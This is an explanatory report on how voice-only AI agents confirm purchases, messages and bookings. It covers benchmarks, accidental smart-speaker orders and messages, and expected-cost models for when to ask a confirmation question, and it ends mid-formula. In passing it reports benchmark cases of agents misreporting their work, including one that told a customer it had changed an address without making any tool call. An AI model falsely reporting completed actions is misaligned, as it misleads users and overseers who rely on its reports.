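# Confirming consequential actions in voice-only AI agents

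## How a spoken request becomes an action, and why speech makes checking hard

A voice-only agent is an AI system that takes spoken requests, answers in speech without using a screen, and can act through other software. Examples include a smart speaker that reorders groceries and the automated agent that answers when a customer calls an internet provider. These agents can spend money, send messages, change bookings and unlock doors, but they generally need the user's permission first. When someone buys something on a phone or computer, a page shows the item, price and address, and the user presses a button to confirm. A voice-only agent has to ask for permission aloud and get a spoken answer. Dialogue engineers, experimental psychologists, security researchers and lawyers have studied how well this works.

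### From wake word to order

Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a smart speaker to "order more dog food". The device listens continuously for its wake word, such as "Alexa", and starts treating speech as a request when it detects that word. A small program compares incoming sound with the pattern of the wake word and passes the audio on once the match is close enough. If the program mistakes another sound for the wake word, the device starts taking commands when nobody addressed it, which is called a false activation.

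A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text, usually with a score for how likely the text is to be right. The system also has to judge when the speaker has finished, which is hard because people pause mid-sentence and change their minds. Next, the system interprets the words by sorting them into an action (place an order) and its details (dog food, and "more", which suggests an earlier purchase). Some mistakes at this stage matter much more than others. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, that one wrong name or number can change the whole operation even when the recogniser got every other word right.

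The four-word request doesn't specify the brand, bag size, seller, price, quantity, delivery address, payment card, or whether this is a single order or a subscription. The agent fills in these details from the order history or, failing that, from a search. The wrong bag can arrive even if the recogniser makes no mistakes, for example because the household has changed brands. The user therefore has most reason to check the choice of product, which is also the part they said least about.

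Once the agent has chosen a product, it issues a tool call, which is a structured instruction to other software. Here the call would contain a product number, a quantity, an address and a payment method. The shop's software accepts or rejects the call and returns a result, which the agent turns into a spoken reply.

*Voxtral 3*, published by the French AI company Mistral with its voice models, gives an example of a spoken request becoming an action. A caller wants to book an appointment using a referral letter written in French, and corrects the reference number halfway through giving it. The agent looks up the letter, offers Tuesday at 5:45 pm and asks whether to book. After the caller says "Yes, please", the agent sends a tool call to book "Nov 3 17:45", the software returns "confirmed", and the agent reports that the booking is done. The caller hears the question and the report but not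 the tool call between them, and has to trust that it matches what the agent offered.

In their survey, Xu and colleagues use "commitment boundary" for the point at which an interpretation stops being provisional and becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that other software can execute. After that point, saying "no, cat food" is no longer enough, and somebody has to cancel something. A confirmation question therefore belongs just before the boundary. Xu and colleagues warn that a system can cross it too early if it starts preparing an action while the user is still talking.

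The survey also separates several events that an agent's "done" doesn't distinguish. Choosing a tool is different from running it, running it does not prove that the record changed, and a changed record may still not be what the user wanted. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a test call in which the agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address but had made no tool call.

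### A chain of components or a single model

The steps above form a chain, or cascade. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes the standard version in its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* as a speech-to-text model, a language model and a text-to-speech model, connected by software. The alternative is an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound directly as input and can go from the user's voice to a tool call without producing a transcript.

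Each design makes checking harder in a different way. A chain produces an intermediate transcript and recogniser score, so a designer can have the agent ask a question when the score for the product name is low. But each stage adds delay, early errors carry into later stages, and plain text omits tone and overlapping speech, so "yes" and a doubtful "ye-es?" can look the same. An audio-language model can keep that difference, although Xu and colleagues caution that the model may not use it. It is also harder to locate where a decision was made, because the same model processes the speech and chooses the action.

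In one comparison of tool calling that the survey reports, an integrated model scored 85.56% with a delay of 0.648 seconds, and a cascade scored 91.33% with a delay of 2.77 seconds. About two more seconds of silence are unpleasant in conversation, but they seem worth accepting for about six points of accuracy when the action costs money. The survey does not favour either design, but it argues for keeping an explicit authorisation step for consequential actions even where one model does all the rest.

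### Which actions need permission

A consequential action is one that costs money, discloses something, affects safety or is hard to undo. Starting a timer meets none of these criteria. Ordering dog food costs money but is fairly easy to reverse before the parcel leaves. A message to an employer may cost nothing but be impossible to take back. Unlocking the front door takes a second to reverse, but someone may already have walked in. These are matters of degree, and the same spoken words can request a more or less consequential action. For example, "order more" might mean one bag or a monthly delivery.

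Engineers often use a simpler distinction, between actions that only read a record and actions that write to it. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report on an audio-language model, describes training that uses this distinction. After each practice conversation, a program checks whether the database ended in the right state, then rejects any change outside a permitted set. Another check covers the model's conduct, including whether it obtained confirmation before writing where the task required it. A correct final state does not excuse a skipped confirmation. This rule makes sense for orders and bookings, but the read/write distinction misses disclosure, since reading a medical appointment aloud changes no record but reveals the appointment to anyone who can hear.

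For permission to be valid, the user has to know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw the agreement afterwards. The law treats these conditions in more detail.

### What the user loses without a screen

On a screen, the user can reread the order, see the price beside the seller's name, compare three products side by side, leave the page open while checking the cupboard, and return to it later. A listener hears speech once, in order, at the speaker's pace, and has no record of it afterwards unless some other system keeps one.

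A full spoken check of the order might run: "One fifteen-kilo bag of adult chicken dog food, forty-two dollars and ninety-nine cents, sold by Hill Road Pets, arriving Thursday at your home address, charged to the card ending four four seven one." That is 33 words, or about thirteen seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Describing three products this way takes forty seconds, and by then the listener is comparing the third price with a memory of the first. Designers therefore shorten the question to something like "Shall I order your usual dog food?", and a user who says yes accepts the price, the seller and the other omitted details without hearing them.

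A listener can ask the agent to repeat itself, but only after noticing that something was missing, and "fifteen" misheard as "fifty" sounds complete. Mistral's example contains a subtler case. The referral letter ends with "Dr Martin, Clinique du Parc", where one would expect the signature of the doctor who wrote it, and the agent tells the caller that Dr Martin is the dermatologist. That may be correct, but a caller with the letter on a screen could see where the name appears and question whether Dr Martin is the dermatologist or the referring doctor.

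Other people in the room can also hear the agent's question and answer it. In one of the simulated calls from Ray and colleagues, a customer is exchanging a jigsaw puzzle. The agent has said "To confirm, you want to exchange the puzzle" when the customer tells someone else to wait a moment. The agent drops its confirmation and replies to the aside. Ray and colleagues also measured how often agents correctly ignored coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks meant for other people. OpenAI's model did so 6% of the time, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. Newer models do better on at least part of this. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports that its model responded to background speech 13% of the time, down from 73% for the previous version. But some of the ambiguity comes from speech itself, since "mm-hmm" during a read-back can mean "go on" or "yes, buy it", an ambiguity that a button press avoids.

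### What voice agents can do at the end of 2026

Amazon's Echo speakers have taken orders for goods for years, including some that nobody meant to place. Travel bookings are newer. In October 2026, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Amazon's Alexa+ assistant and the travel company eDreams ODIGEO had formed a partnership to let people plan and book flights, hotels, rail and car rental through an Echo, with a rollout due in the following weeks. In May, the booking site Priceline was still "working toward" trips that travellers manage entirely by voice, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*.

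Some features that carry a voice assistant's name need a screen. Alexa for Shopping now handles more than 100 account tasks, including skipping a subscription delivery, tracking a refund and changing where the courier leaves a parcel. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) explains that users reach these features through the Amazon app or the desktop website. Because those users have a page to look at, the features are poor evidence of what a speaker without a screen can do.

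The telephone is the clearer example of voice-only action at scale. SpaceXSI, formerly called xAI, says its Grok Voice model answers about 20,000 customer calls a day for the satellite internet provider Starlink. *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* (Riley, 2026) also reports the company's claims that the agent resolves roughly 70% of the calls without a human and that one sales call in four ends in a purchase during the call. Tesla drivers also use Grok Voice to check calendars and answer email. Although a car has a display, drivers can't readily use it to proofread while driving.

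### How often they get it right

The standard test is τ-Voice, which Ray and colleagues at the customer-service company Sierra built with a Princeton researcher. It has 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. A language model plays the customer, a speech synthesiser turns its replies into speech, and the agent under test must use its tools to make the right changes. A task counts as complete when the database ends in the correct state and, where it matters, the agent has told the customer the right things. In March 2026 the best text model completed 85% of the tasks. The three voice systems completed between 31% and 51% in clean audio, and between 26% and 38% once the researchers added noise, accents and interruptions.

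When these problems were added one at a time on the retail tasks, accents lowered scores by an average of ten percentage points, interruptions and other turn-taking behavior by seven, and noise by four. The effect of accents varied widely between models. xAI's model fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's barely changed. The accents were synthetic, so the exact sizes of these effects are only indicative.

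Those scores are already out of date. By April, Sierra's *τ-voice* reported a score of 67% for the best voice system and credited most of the latest jump to models that reason before they act. By mid-November, the best system scored 79.9% on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The firm also runs live calls in which people carry out errands such as booking a dental check-up or, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45.

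| System | τ-Voice tasks completed | Success in live calls with people |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Live, in the bottom row, is nearly as good as anything on the list at short errands but fails more than two thirds of the longer tasks, where the agent must verify a customer, follow a policy document and often make several changes in one call. Doing well at ordering pizza is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a disputed bill. Small gaps between systems also deserve little weight, since Sierra's 67% was for an xAI model that Artificial Analysis appears to list at 52.1%.

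Scores were lower again on a harder test. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems in simulated calls on degraded telephone audio, in settings from banking to walking directions. The best completed 49.0% of the tasks, and the next two completed 43.3% and 39.8%. (The test did not include Grok Voice 3.0 or GPT-Live-1.) The best system reached the correct end state in 77.9% of conversations, but many of those still failed on other conditions, which could include taking the prescribed actions, saying or refusing the right thing, or guiding a walker by an efficient route.

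Agents often fail a task by getting stuck rather than by making a wrong purchase. In τ-Voice, the most common obstacle was authentication, where agents misheard names and emails even when the customer spelled them out. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 77 to the agent. Of those, 29 began with faulty reasoning, 26 with faulty transcription and 12 with something the agent made up. A read-back could catch many of the transcription errors and some of the reasoning errors, but not an agent's false report that it had made a change.

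The simulated tests provide little evidence of how well people check an agent's actions by ear. The τ-Voice customer has perfect memory and more patience than a real one, and it receives the agent's words as text, so it never mishears a price or loses track of the second option. The live calls involve people, but Artificial Analysis scores them on whether the agent made the correct final tool call, and a call can count even if the participant never asked for a read-back.

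## Purchases and messages that nobody intended

A voice agent can do something its owner never wanted if it activates by mistake, mishears a request, or obeys a child or visitor who shouldn't be using the account. It can also happen when the account holder says yes without understanding the question. A spoken confirmation works best against misheard words. In a letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) gave the example of Alexa setting a timer for 13 minutes instead of 30 in a busy kitchen. The cook hears the wrong number in the reply and repeats the request. This only works because the cook is waiting for an answer, whereas after a false activation nobody is listening for a mistake.

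### How often speakers wake by mistake

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) counted false activations by playing 134 hours of Netflix shows to speakers running the Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft assistants. A camera recorded the lights that come on when a speaker wakes, and the researchers discarded any case where the subtitles contained the wake word. They played the whole set twice in a laboratory at Northeastern University in the US and twice at Imperial College London.

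Their headline figure of up to 0.95 false activations an hour comes from an extreme case, an older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the drama *Riverdale*. The worst device overall in the US laboratory ran Microsoft's Cortana. It produced 54 distinct false activations over the two plays, or one every two and a half to five hours, depending on how many happened both times. A newer Echo Dot with the wake word "Alexa" reached only 0.18 an hour on its worst show. TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* says that speakers wake "up to 19 times a day", but that figure comes from preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues replaced after improving their analysis.

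In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played 13 days of English-language television, news and recorded speech to 11 smart speakers. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times and kept only those that woke the speaker again.

| Wake word | False activations in 13 days | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 hours |
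| Computer | 80 | 3.9 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 hours |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 13.6 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 34.7 hours |

The two studies report very different results for Apple's speaker, which woke by mistake 51 times in the Northeastern laboratory. The replay rule may explain part of the gap. Dubois and colleagues found that most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the plays, so a rule that drops activations that can't be repeated will undercount them on a device that wakes inconsistently.

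Many of the triggers sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" or "commuter" for "Computer". Others don't, such as a car horn in *The Simpsons* that woke an Echo. Foreign languages, heavy accents and indistinct speech also activate smart speakers, so Dubois and colleagues suggested that people who speak English less clearly or sit further from the device may face a higher risk.

Most of these false activations have no effect. The manufacturer's servers check the same audio with a larger recogniser than the speaker's own and close the connection if they find no wake word. Schönherr and colleagues found that the servers also accepted the false wake word about half the time, depending on the wake word, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197. When the servers do accept one, they still have to extract a command from the audio that follows, and false activations are usually short.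 The median was four seconds or less on every device that Dubois and colleagues tested, although a tenth of those on Apple's speaker lasted ten seconds or more, long enough for a sentence or two.

Those speakers are now at least six years old. In September 2026, researchers at Samsung still described false activations as a persistent problem, because overheard speech can produce a clean transcript of a sensible command, which the assistant then carries out. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) reports a test of a filter on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of them unintended. The dataset covers selected conditions, so this isn't the rate in ordinary homes. The filter uses the sound, the words, what the device was doing, and how the user reacted to earlier mistakes, such as by saying "stop" or "I didn't ask you".

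At one setting, the filter caught 41% of the unintended requests and wrongly rejected 6.5% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. Without the memory of past reactions, it caught 25% and rejected 11%. A more aggressive setting of that simpler version caught 55% but rejected about one in five of those genuine requests. Few customers would accept that, so manufacturers have a strong reason to tolerate some false activations and rely on later steps to prevent harm.

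### Dollhouses and cat food

In the best-known accidental purchase, the device woke correctly. On Christmas night in 2016, six-year-old Brooke Neitzel of Dallas was playing with her family's new Echo Dot, and a large dollhouse and four pounds of cookies later arrived. NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo* quotes her account of the request: "Alexa can you please order me a dollhouse and some cookies?" Her mother tried to cancel immediately, but Amazon replied that the order had already shipped. WEIS Radio's *Six-Year-Old Mistakenly Orders $162 Worth of Treats While Chatting With Amazon Echo* adds that the parents had set up the device without reading the manual or turning on the child lock.

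Amazon told Quartz that it was "nearly impossible to voice shop by accident", because a customer has to ask for a product and then answer "yes" to a confirmation question (*Amazon’s Alexa heard her name*, 2017). Adweek reported a fuller version of the argument, in which the girl would have had to make four mistakes by ordering and then confirming each of the two products.

The fact-checking site Snopes then tried it on two devices. When its testers asked Alexa to play dollhouse with them and to "get me a dollhouse", Alexa started shuffling songs by the band Bauhaus. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa always asked for a yes before completing one. Snopes also noticed that in a video of the family's log, Alexa appeared to reply that it couldn't find an answer.

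These tests make it unlikely that a casual remark alone bought the dollhouse. But the goods did arrive, and the girl's own account includes the word "order". The log also includes it as her mother read it to NBC DFW, though other reports quote the log with "get". We don't know whether the girl said yes when Alexa asked her to confirm. If she did, Amazon's four mistakes come down to one. A child who wants a dollhouse and believes Alexa can give her one will ask for it, agree when Alexa checks, and do the same for the cookies. The confirmation step would then have worked as designed without her parents agreeing to anything.

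She may also not have understood that "yes" would spend her parents' money. Adults can misunderstand too, especially when the question leaves out the price. Such purchases are hard to count because they look like any other confirmed purchase in the log.

The Dallas story caused a second incident. On January 5, 2017, Jim Patton, a morning-show anchor on San Diego's CW6, said on air, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers reported that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses. *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) blamed Amazon's decision to turn on voice purchasing by default even though the devices didn't distinguish between people.

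Nobody has confirmed that any dollhouse order was completed, although later retellings described viewers receiving them. In The Verge's *Amazon’s Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017), Patton said the station had received a handful of reports and he didn't think any purchase had gone through. Amazon accepted that the broadcast may have activated devices but said no orders followed, and Quartz corrected its story. Snopes looked for affected customers and found none.

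In October 2017, a British television advertisement for the Echo Dot showed a man saying "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food" and Alexa asking whether he wanted to buy it. A viewer complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) that the advertisement had made their own Echo Dot place an order. Amazon confirmed that the device had created a purchase order that day and that the customer had cancelled it immediately. It also said that it marks its advertisements so that Echos ignore them, and that the order would have been cancelled automatically if the customer had never confirmed it.

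The ASA rejected the complaint in February 2018. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) described this as the ASA's first ruling on a television advertisement that had set off a voice assistant. The ASA concluded that nobody could make a purchase without the account owner's knowledge, because purchases needed active confirmation. This reasoning assumes that a device will accept a confirmation only from someone who means to give it.

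Amazon also has ways to detect when a broadcast wakes an Echo. Schönherr and colleagues took apart the software of an older Echo and found a list of 50 audio fingerprints, mostly from advertisements for Amazon products, which the company refreshed about once a week. If a live programme wakes many Echos at the same moment, Amazon's servers can detect the surge and stop the devices. Neither measure helps when a conversation in one household wakes the device.

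There is no public figure for how often accidental orders happen. In 2018 the two senators asked Amazon how many complaints it had received about Echos misinterpreting commands. Amazon replied that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about an Echo mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, but gave no number for purchases or for misinterpreted commands in general. GeekWire noted that physical products ordered through Alexa qualify for free returns, so even a complete count of complaints would leave out customers who sent the goods back without complaining.

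### The Portland message

The senators were asking about an incident in Portland, Oregon, that became public in May 2018. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* describes how a couple were talking about hardwood floors when their Echo recorded them and sent the audio to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The employee phoned and told them to unplug their devices. Amazon explained the sequence as follows:

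1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke.
2. Alexa interpreted the talk that followed as a "send message" request.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa said the name followed by "right?", and interpreted more background talk as "right".

Alexa therefore asked two questions aloud, and the couple evidently noticed neither. They had devices in every room, and in its explanation, Amazon didn't say how close they were to the one that was speaking. The second question was also poorly worded, because it checked the recipient's name without mentioning a message or a recording. Even someone who half heard it would have had little reason to guess that Alexa was about to send their conversation to someone.

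Something similar had happened in Cary, North Carolina, the year before. Rob Signore told WRAL TechWire that one of his Echos had sent a 20-second recording to his insurance agent without asking him to verify anything. Amazon said at the time that it had received no similar complaints. The Portland incident suggests that Alexa may have asked and he didn't notice, but the WRAL report doesn't establish what happened.

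The senators wrote that they were concerned the Portland device had "performed precisely how it was designed" (quoted in GigaLaw, *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*). That seems a fair reading of Amazon's explanation. The recogniser made errors, as all recognisers do, and the design relied on those errors being unlikely to coincide.

### Why four unlikely errors can coincide

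Suppose that each of the four Portland errors has a 1% chance of happening during any short stretch of conversation near the device. If the errors are independent, the chance of all four happening is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million. Confirmation questions would then be excellent protection, because each additional one would make an accident a hundred times less likely.

But the errors in Portland all came from the same conversation, picked up by the same microphone in the same room. Suppose that one stretch of conversation in every 1,000 is especially confusing to the device, perhaps because two people are talking indistinctly and using many names, and that each error has a 50% chance of occurring during such a stretch. If the chance at other times is slightly below 1%, each error is as common overall as before. The probability that a stretch is confusing and produces all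 four errors is then 0.001 × 0.5⁴, or one in 16,000, which is over 6,000 times the independent estimate. In a billion stretches of conversation, the independent estimate gives 10 unwanted messages and the second calculation gives 62,500.

These numbers are assumptions chosen to show the effect. The true chances are probably much lower, given that Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints when customers were talking to Alexa billions of times a month. But people can complain only if they find out, and the Portland couple found out because the recipient phoned them.

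The server checks that failed about half the time are direct evidence that the two recognisers tend to make errors on the same audio. If their errors were unrelated and the second recogniser was wrong about 1% of the time, it would have let through about one false activation in a hundred.

A confirmation question may be an even weaker check than that. The device has to reopen its microphone to hear the answer, and according to Amazon's letter, the user doesn't need to repeat the wake word when a request takes several turns. The question therefore removes the one barrier that normally keeps background talk out. Because the agent is now listening for a particular kind of reply, a stray word that would make no sense as a new request can pass for a contact's name. People also say "right", "yeah" and "OK" to each other all the time, and the agent can mistake these for confirmation. They are much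 less likely to say a purchase code by chance. Newer agents still have this problem, as the simulated calls in the previous section showed.

Asking again helps less than one might expect. During the confusing stretches in the example, asking a second time through the same microphone would only halve the risk, from one in 16,000 to one in 32,000. Adding a check that fails independently 1% of the time would cut it to one in 1.6 million. In Dallas, if Brooke Neitzel did say yes to the dollhouse, she would probably have said yes again, because she still wanted it.

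## Deciding when to ask: weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

A confirmation question takes the user a few seconds, but skipping it risks a mistake that may do far more harm than the delay. After hearing a request, an agent has four options. It can accept what it heard and act on it. It can confirm implicitly, by repeating what it understood while moving on, so that silence counts as agreement. It can confirm explicitly, by asking a question and waiting for the answer. Or it can reject what it heard and ask the user to say it again.

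Designers used to choose among these options by comparing the recogniser's score with a few fixed thresholds. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, objected that designers usually set the thresholds by intuition and did not account for the cost of a mistake. Paek and Horvitz (2003) had already proposed that a system should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add these up, and take the action with the highest total, but their users had to supply the values. Bohus and Rudnicky (2001, 2005) estimated costs from recorded dialogues and found that accepting a wrong hypothesis cost more than rejecting a right one. They considered only accepting and rejecting, whereas Skantze estimated costs from data for all four options.

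### Four cost functions

Skantze's data came from HIGGINS, a Swedish dialogue system that guided pedestrians around a virtual city. The system had no direct access to users' positions, so it inferred them from remarks such as "I can see a red building". Sixteen people produced 2,007 utterances. Skantze measured cost in syllables spoken by the user and the system, because the total number of syllables predicted user satisfaction better than anything else in the data (R² = 0.622).

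The formulas use the following quantities. The values are for a user who says "I want to go to an ATM".

- *p* is the probability that the system recognised the request correctly.
- *M* is the number of extra syllables that a misunderstanding adds (261.6). This is the average amount of talk before a user either reached the wrong destination or restated the goal.
- *R* is the number of syllables needed to recover a detail that the system rejected (15).
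- *I*₁ and *I*₀ are the syllables spent on an implicit confirmation when the system is right (3.1) and wrong (4.2).
- *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the same for an explicit confirmation (4.4 and 5.1).
- *s* is the probability that the user lets a wrong implicit confirmation stand (0.82).
- *n* is the probability that the user fails to confirm a correct explicit question (0.33).

| Option | Expected cost | For the ATM |
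|---|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − *p*) × *M* | 261.6(1 − *p*) |
| Confirm implicitly | *p* × *I*₁ + (1 − *p*) × (*I*₀ + *s* × *M*) | 3.1*p* + 218.7(1 − *p*) |
| Confirm explicitly | *p* × (*E*₁ + *n* × *R*) + (1 − *p*) × *E*₀ | 9.35*p* + 5.1(1 − *p*) |
| Reject | *p* × *R* | 15*p* |

Skantze thought the two failure rates might be so high because the system's confirmations were bare fragments such as "Red?", spoken without much attention to intonation, and users often didn't realise what they were for. A modern agent that asks in full sentences should do better. The two failures also have very different consequences. If the user didn't respond to an explicit question, HIGGINS dropped the detail and had to recover it, at a cost of 15 syllables. If the user didn't object to a wrong implicit confirmation, HIGGINS kept the detail and the whole misunderstanding went ahead, at a cost of 261.6 syllables.

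Here are the expected costs for the ATM at three values of *p*:

| Probability of being right | Accept | Confirm implicitly | Confirm explicitly | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 183.1 | 154.0 | **6.4** | **4.5** |
| 0.90 | 26.2 | 24.7 | **8.9** | 13.5 |
| 0.98 | **5.2** | 7.4 | 9.3 | 14.7 |

At *p* = 0.30, rejecting has the lowest cost, followed closely by explicit confirmation. At 0.90, explicit confirmation has by far the lowest cost, and at 0.98, accepting without asking costs less. Explicit confirmation and rejecting cost the same when 9.35*p* + 5.1(1 − *p*) = 15*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.47. Explicit confirmation and accepting cost the same when 9.35*p* + 5.1(1 − *p*) = 261.6(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.96. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is between about 0.47 and 0.96.

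Implicit confirmation is never the best option for the ATM, because users missed so many of the errors. If users had left only a fifth of the errors uncorrected, implicit confirmation would have been better than the explicit question at *p* = 0.90.

The limits also depend on what the user said. "I can see a mailbox" ruled out 78% of the user's possible locations, so it was worth getting right. Under Skantze's parameters, an explicit question is the best option for it at probabilities between about 0.11 and 0.76. "I can see a two storey building" ruled out only 12%, so it never justified a question, and the system should have accepted it above about 0.71 and otherwise ignored it. A probability of 0.85 is therefore enough to accept the mailbox or the building but not the ATM.

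### When a mistake costs ten times as much

If a misunderstanding costs 2,616 syllables instead of 261.6 and nothing else changes, the lower limit stays at 0.47, because *M* doesn't appear in the formulas for rejecting or for asking explicitly. The upper limit rises to about 0.996, so the agent can skip the question only if the chance of error is at most about 0.36%, roughly a tenth of the previous 3.5%.

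A designer can't easily establish that a request is 99.6% likely to be right. At that level, 1,000 requests should contain four errors, so it would take many thousands of recordings to distinguish 99.6% from 99%. Skantze warned that a recogniser's score has to be converted before it can be treated as a probability. The score also covers only the words, whereas *p* has to include the risk that the agent chooses the wrong bag of dog food. For an expensive action, it is usually more practical to ask every time.

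The formulas also deal with one detail at a time. For two details that may each be right or wrong, Skantze counted four possible states, 16 combinations of actions and 64 costs. By the same arithmetic, an order with five details (product, quantity, seller, address and card) has 32 states, 1,024 combinations and 32,768 costs. Estimating all of those from recordings is impractical, so a real system has to simplify. Skantze didn't test whether a system using the calculated thresholds would outperform one with hand-picked ones.

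### Allowing for a mistaken yes

The accidents in the previous section show that users don't always notice when a confirmation question is wrong, but Skantze's formula for explicit confirmation assumes they do. When the system has misheard, the formula counts only *E*₀, the few syllables it takes to ask and hear "no".

Let *y* be the probability that the agent gets a yes to a wrong question, whether because the user wasn't listening or because the microphone picked up somebody else's "yeah". The cost of explicit confirmation becomes

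*p* × (*E*₁ + *n* × *R*) + (1 − *p*) × (*E*₀ + *y* × *M*).

Skantze's paper gives no value for *y*, so this example uses 10%. Out of 1,000 requests with *p* = 0.90, the agent misunderstands 100. If it never asks, it carries out all 100 mistakes. If it asks every time, it still carries out the ten that users wrongly confirm. Lowering the threshold further can't prevent those ten, because the agent is already asking about every request. Frequent questions may also raise *y*, as people get used to saying yes.

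The extra term also changes which option has the lowest cost. With the tenfold cost of a mistake and *p* = 0.90, asking now costs about 35 syllables and rejecting costs 13.5. The range of *p* in which asking is the best choice shrinks from 0.47–0.996 to about 0.98–0.996. This result shouldn't be taken too literally, because the model also assumes the system will hear the user correctly after a rejection. But it shows that a question gives weak protection against a serious mistake if people often answer it wrongly.

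The harm that remains after asking every time is (1 − *p*) × *y* × *M*. A designer can reduce it by making the agent better at understanding requests, by having it ask in a way that gets fewer mistaken yeses, or by making mistakes less harmful, such as by holding an order for an hour so the user can cancel it. Halving any one of the three factors halves the remaining harm.

### What syllables can't measure

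Syllables were a sensible unit for HIGGINS because a mistake there only led to more talking. Converting money into syllables requires some assumptions. Suppose that a user values an hour at $20 and that people speak about 225 syllables a minute. The $42.99 bag of dog food is then worth roughly 29,000 syllables, and the agent should skip the question only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in 3,000. The refund policy matters more than the price here, because if the user can return the bag for free with ten minutes' effort, the mistake is equivalent to only about 2,250 syllables, which is close to the tenfold example above.

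Harm to privacy is much harder to express in money. The couple in Portland lost no money when their Echo sent their conversation to an employee, and they might have valued the harm differently. The harm can also fall on someone outside the conversation, such as a friend whose medical news the agent forwards to the wrong person.

Irreversible actions raise a different problem because expected cost is an average. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected cost as paying a dollar, but most people would much rather pay the dollar. A designer can give rare disasters extra weight to reflect this, but choosing the weight takes judgement, so the model loses some of its advantage over intuition.

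The decision also depends on who weighs the costs. A company that runs a telephone agent pays for each minute of the call, while the customer pays for most of the wrong orders, so a company that minimised only its own costs would ask too few questions.

### Acting before the user has finished

In Skantze's model, the user has stopped talking by the time the system decides. Newer systems can issue a tool call while the user is still mid-sentence, which shortens the silence before a reply but can cause errors even when the agent hears every word correctly. If someone says "book Friday, no, Thursday", the agent may have already booked Friday by the time it hears "no".

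In *Heard Enough to Act*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise the earliest moment it could act. They used language models and speech synthesis to create 26,694 dialogues (786 hours of audio), and marked the point in each request where the user had specified the tool and every required detail. The model makes a decision after every 0.6 seconds of audio. While the user is speaking, it can wait, signal that it has a likely tool but lacks some details, signal that it is ready to act, or hold because it has already acted on the request.

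When the resulting call was correct, it started an average of 1.8 to 2.0 seconds earlier than in a system that waited for the end of the turn. A minority of long requests accounted for much of that average, and only about half of the correct calls started before the user finished. Unnecessary calls were a more serious problem. Even in the version with the fewest such errors, 59% of the turns on which it signaled readiness didn't need a call. About two thirds of the calls made by the system that waited were also unnecessary, though it missed far fewer of the necessary ones. Peng and colleagues concluded that early calls aren't yet precise enough for an agent to commit to them.

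*DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the integrated model used in the first section's comparison of speed and accuracy. The model divides the conversation into 160-millisecond slices. In each slice, it takes in the user's audio and produces both its own speech and up to ten tokens (fragments of text) on a separate channel for plans and tool calls. It can therefore start an action without interrupting itself. If a user says "play some Beatles songs" while the assistant is discussing something else, the assistant starts the music and keeps talking.

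In 900 test cases, DuplexSLA scored 85.67% on single requests, against 89.33% for a chain of separate components. It was slightly ahead on casual requests like the one for the Beatles, with 96.00% against 95.33%. When one sentence contained several requests, it was about four seconds faster, at 0.68 seconds against 4.71, but less accurate, at 75.00% against 89.33%. The 50 functions it learned control car cabins and smart homes, including music and air conditioning. A driver who gets the wrong song can ask for another, so the results don't justify using the same approach for payments.

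If a tool allows cancellation for a short time, the agent can start early and then withdraw the call. Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, use an expected-cost rule for this. At the last moment when cancelling would still work, the system cancels if

*C*ₛ × *q* > *C*꜀ + *b* × *g* × (1 − *q*).

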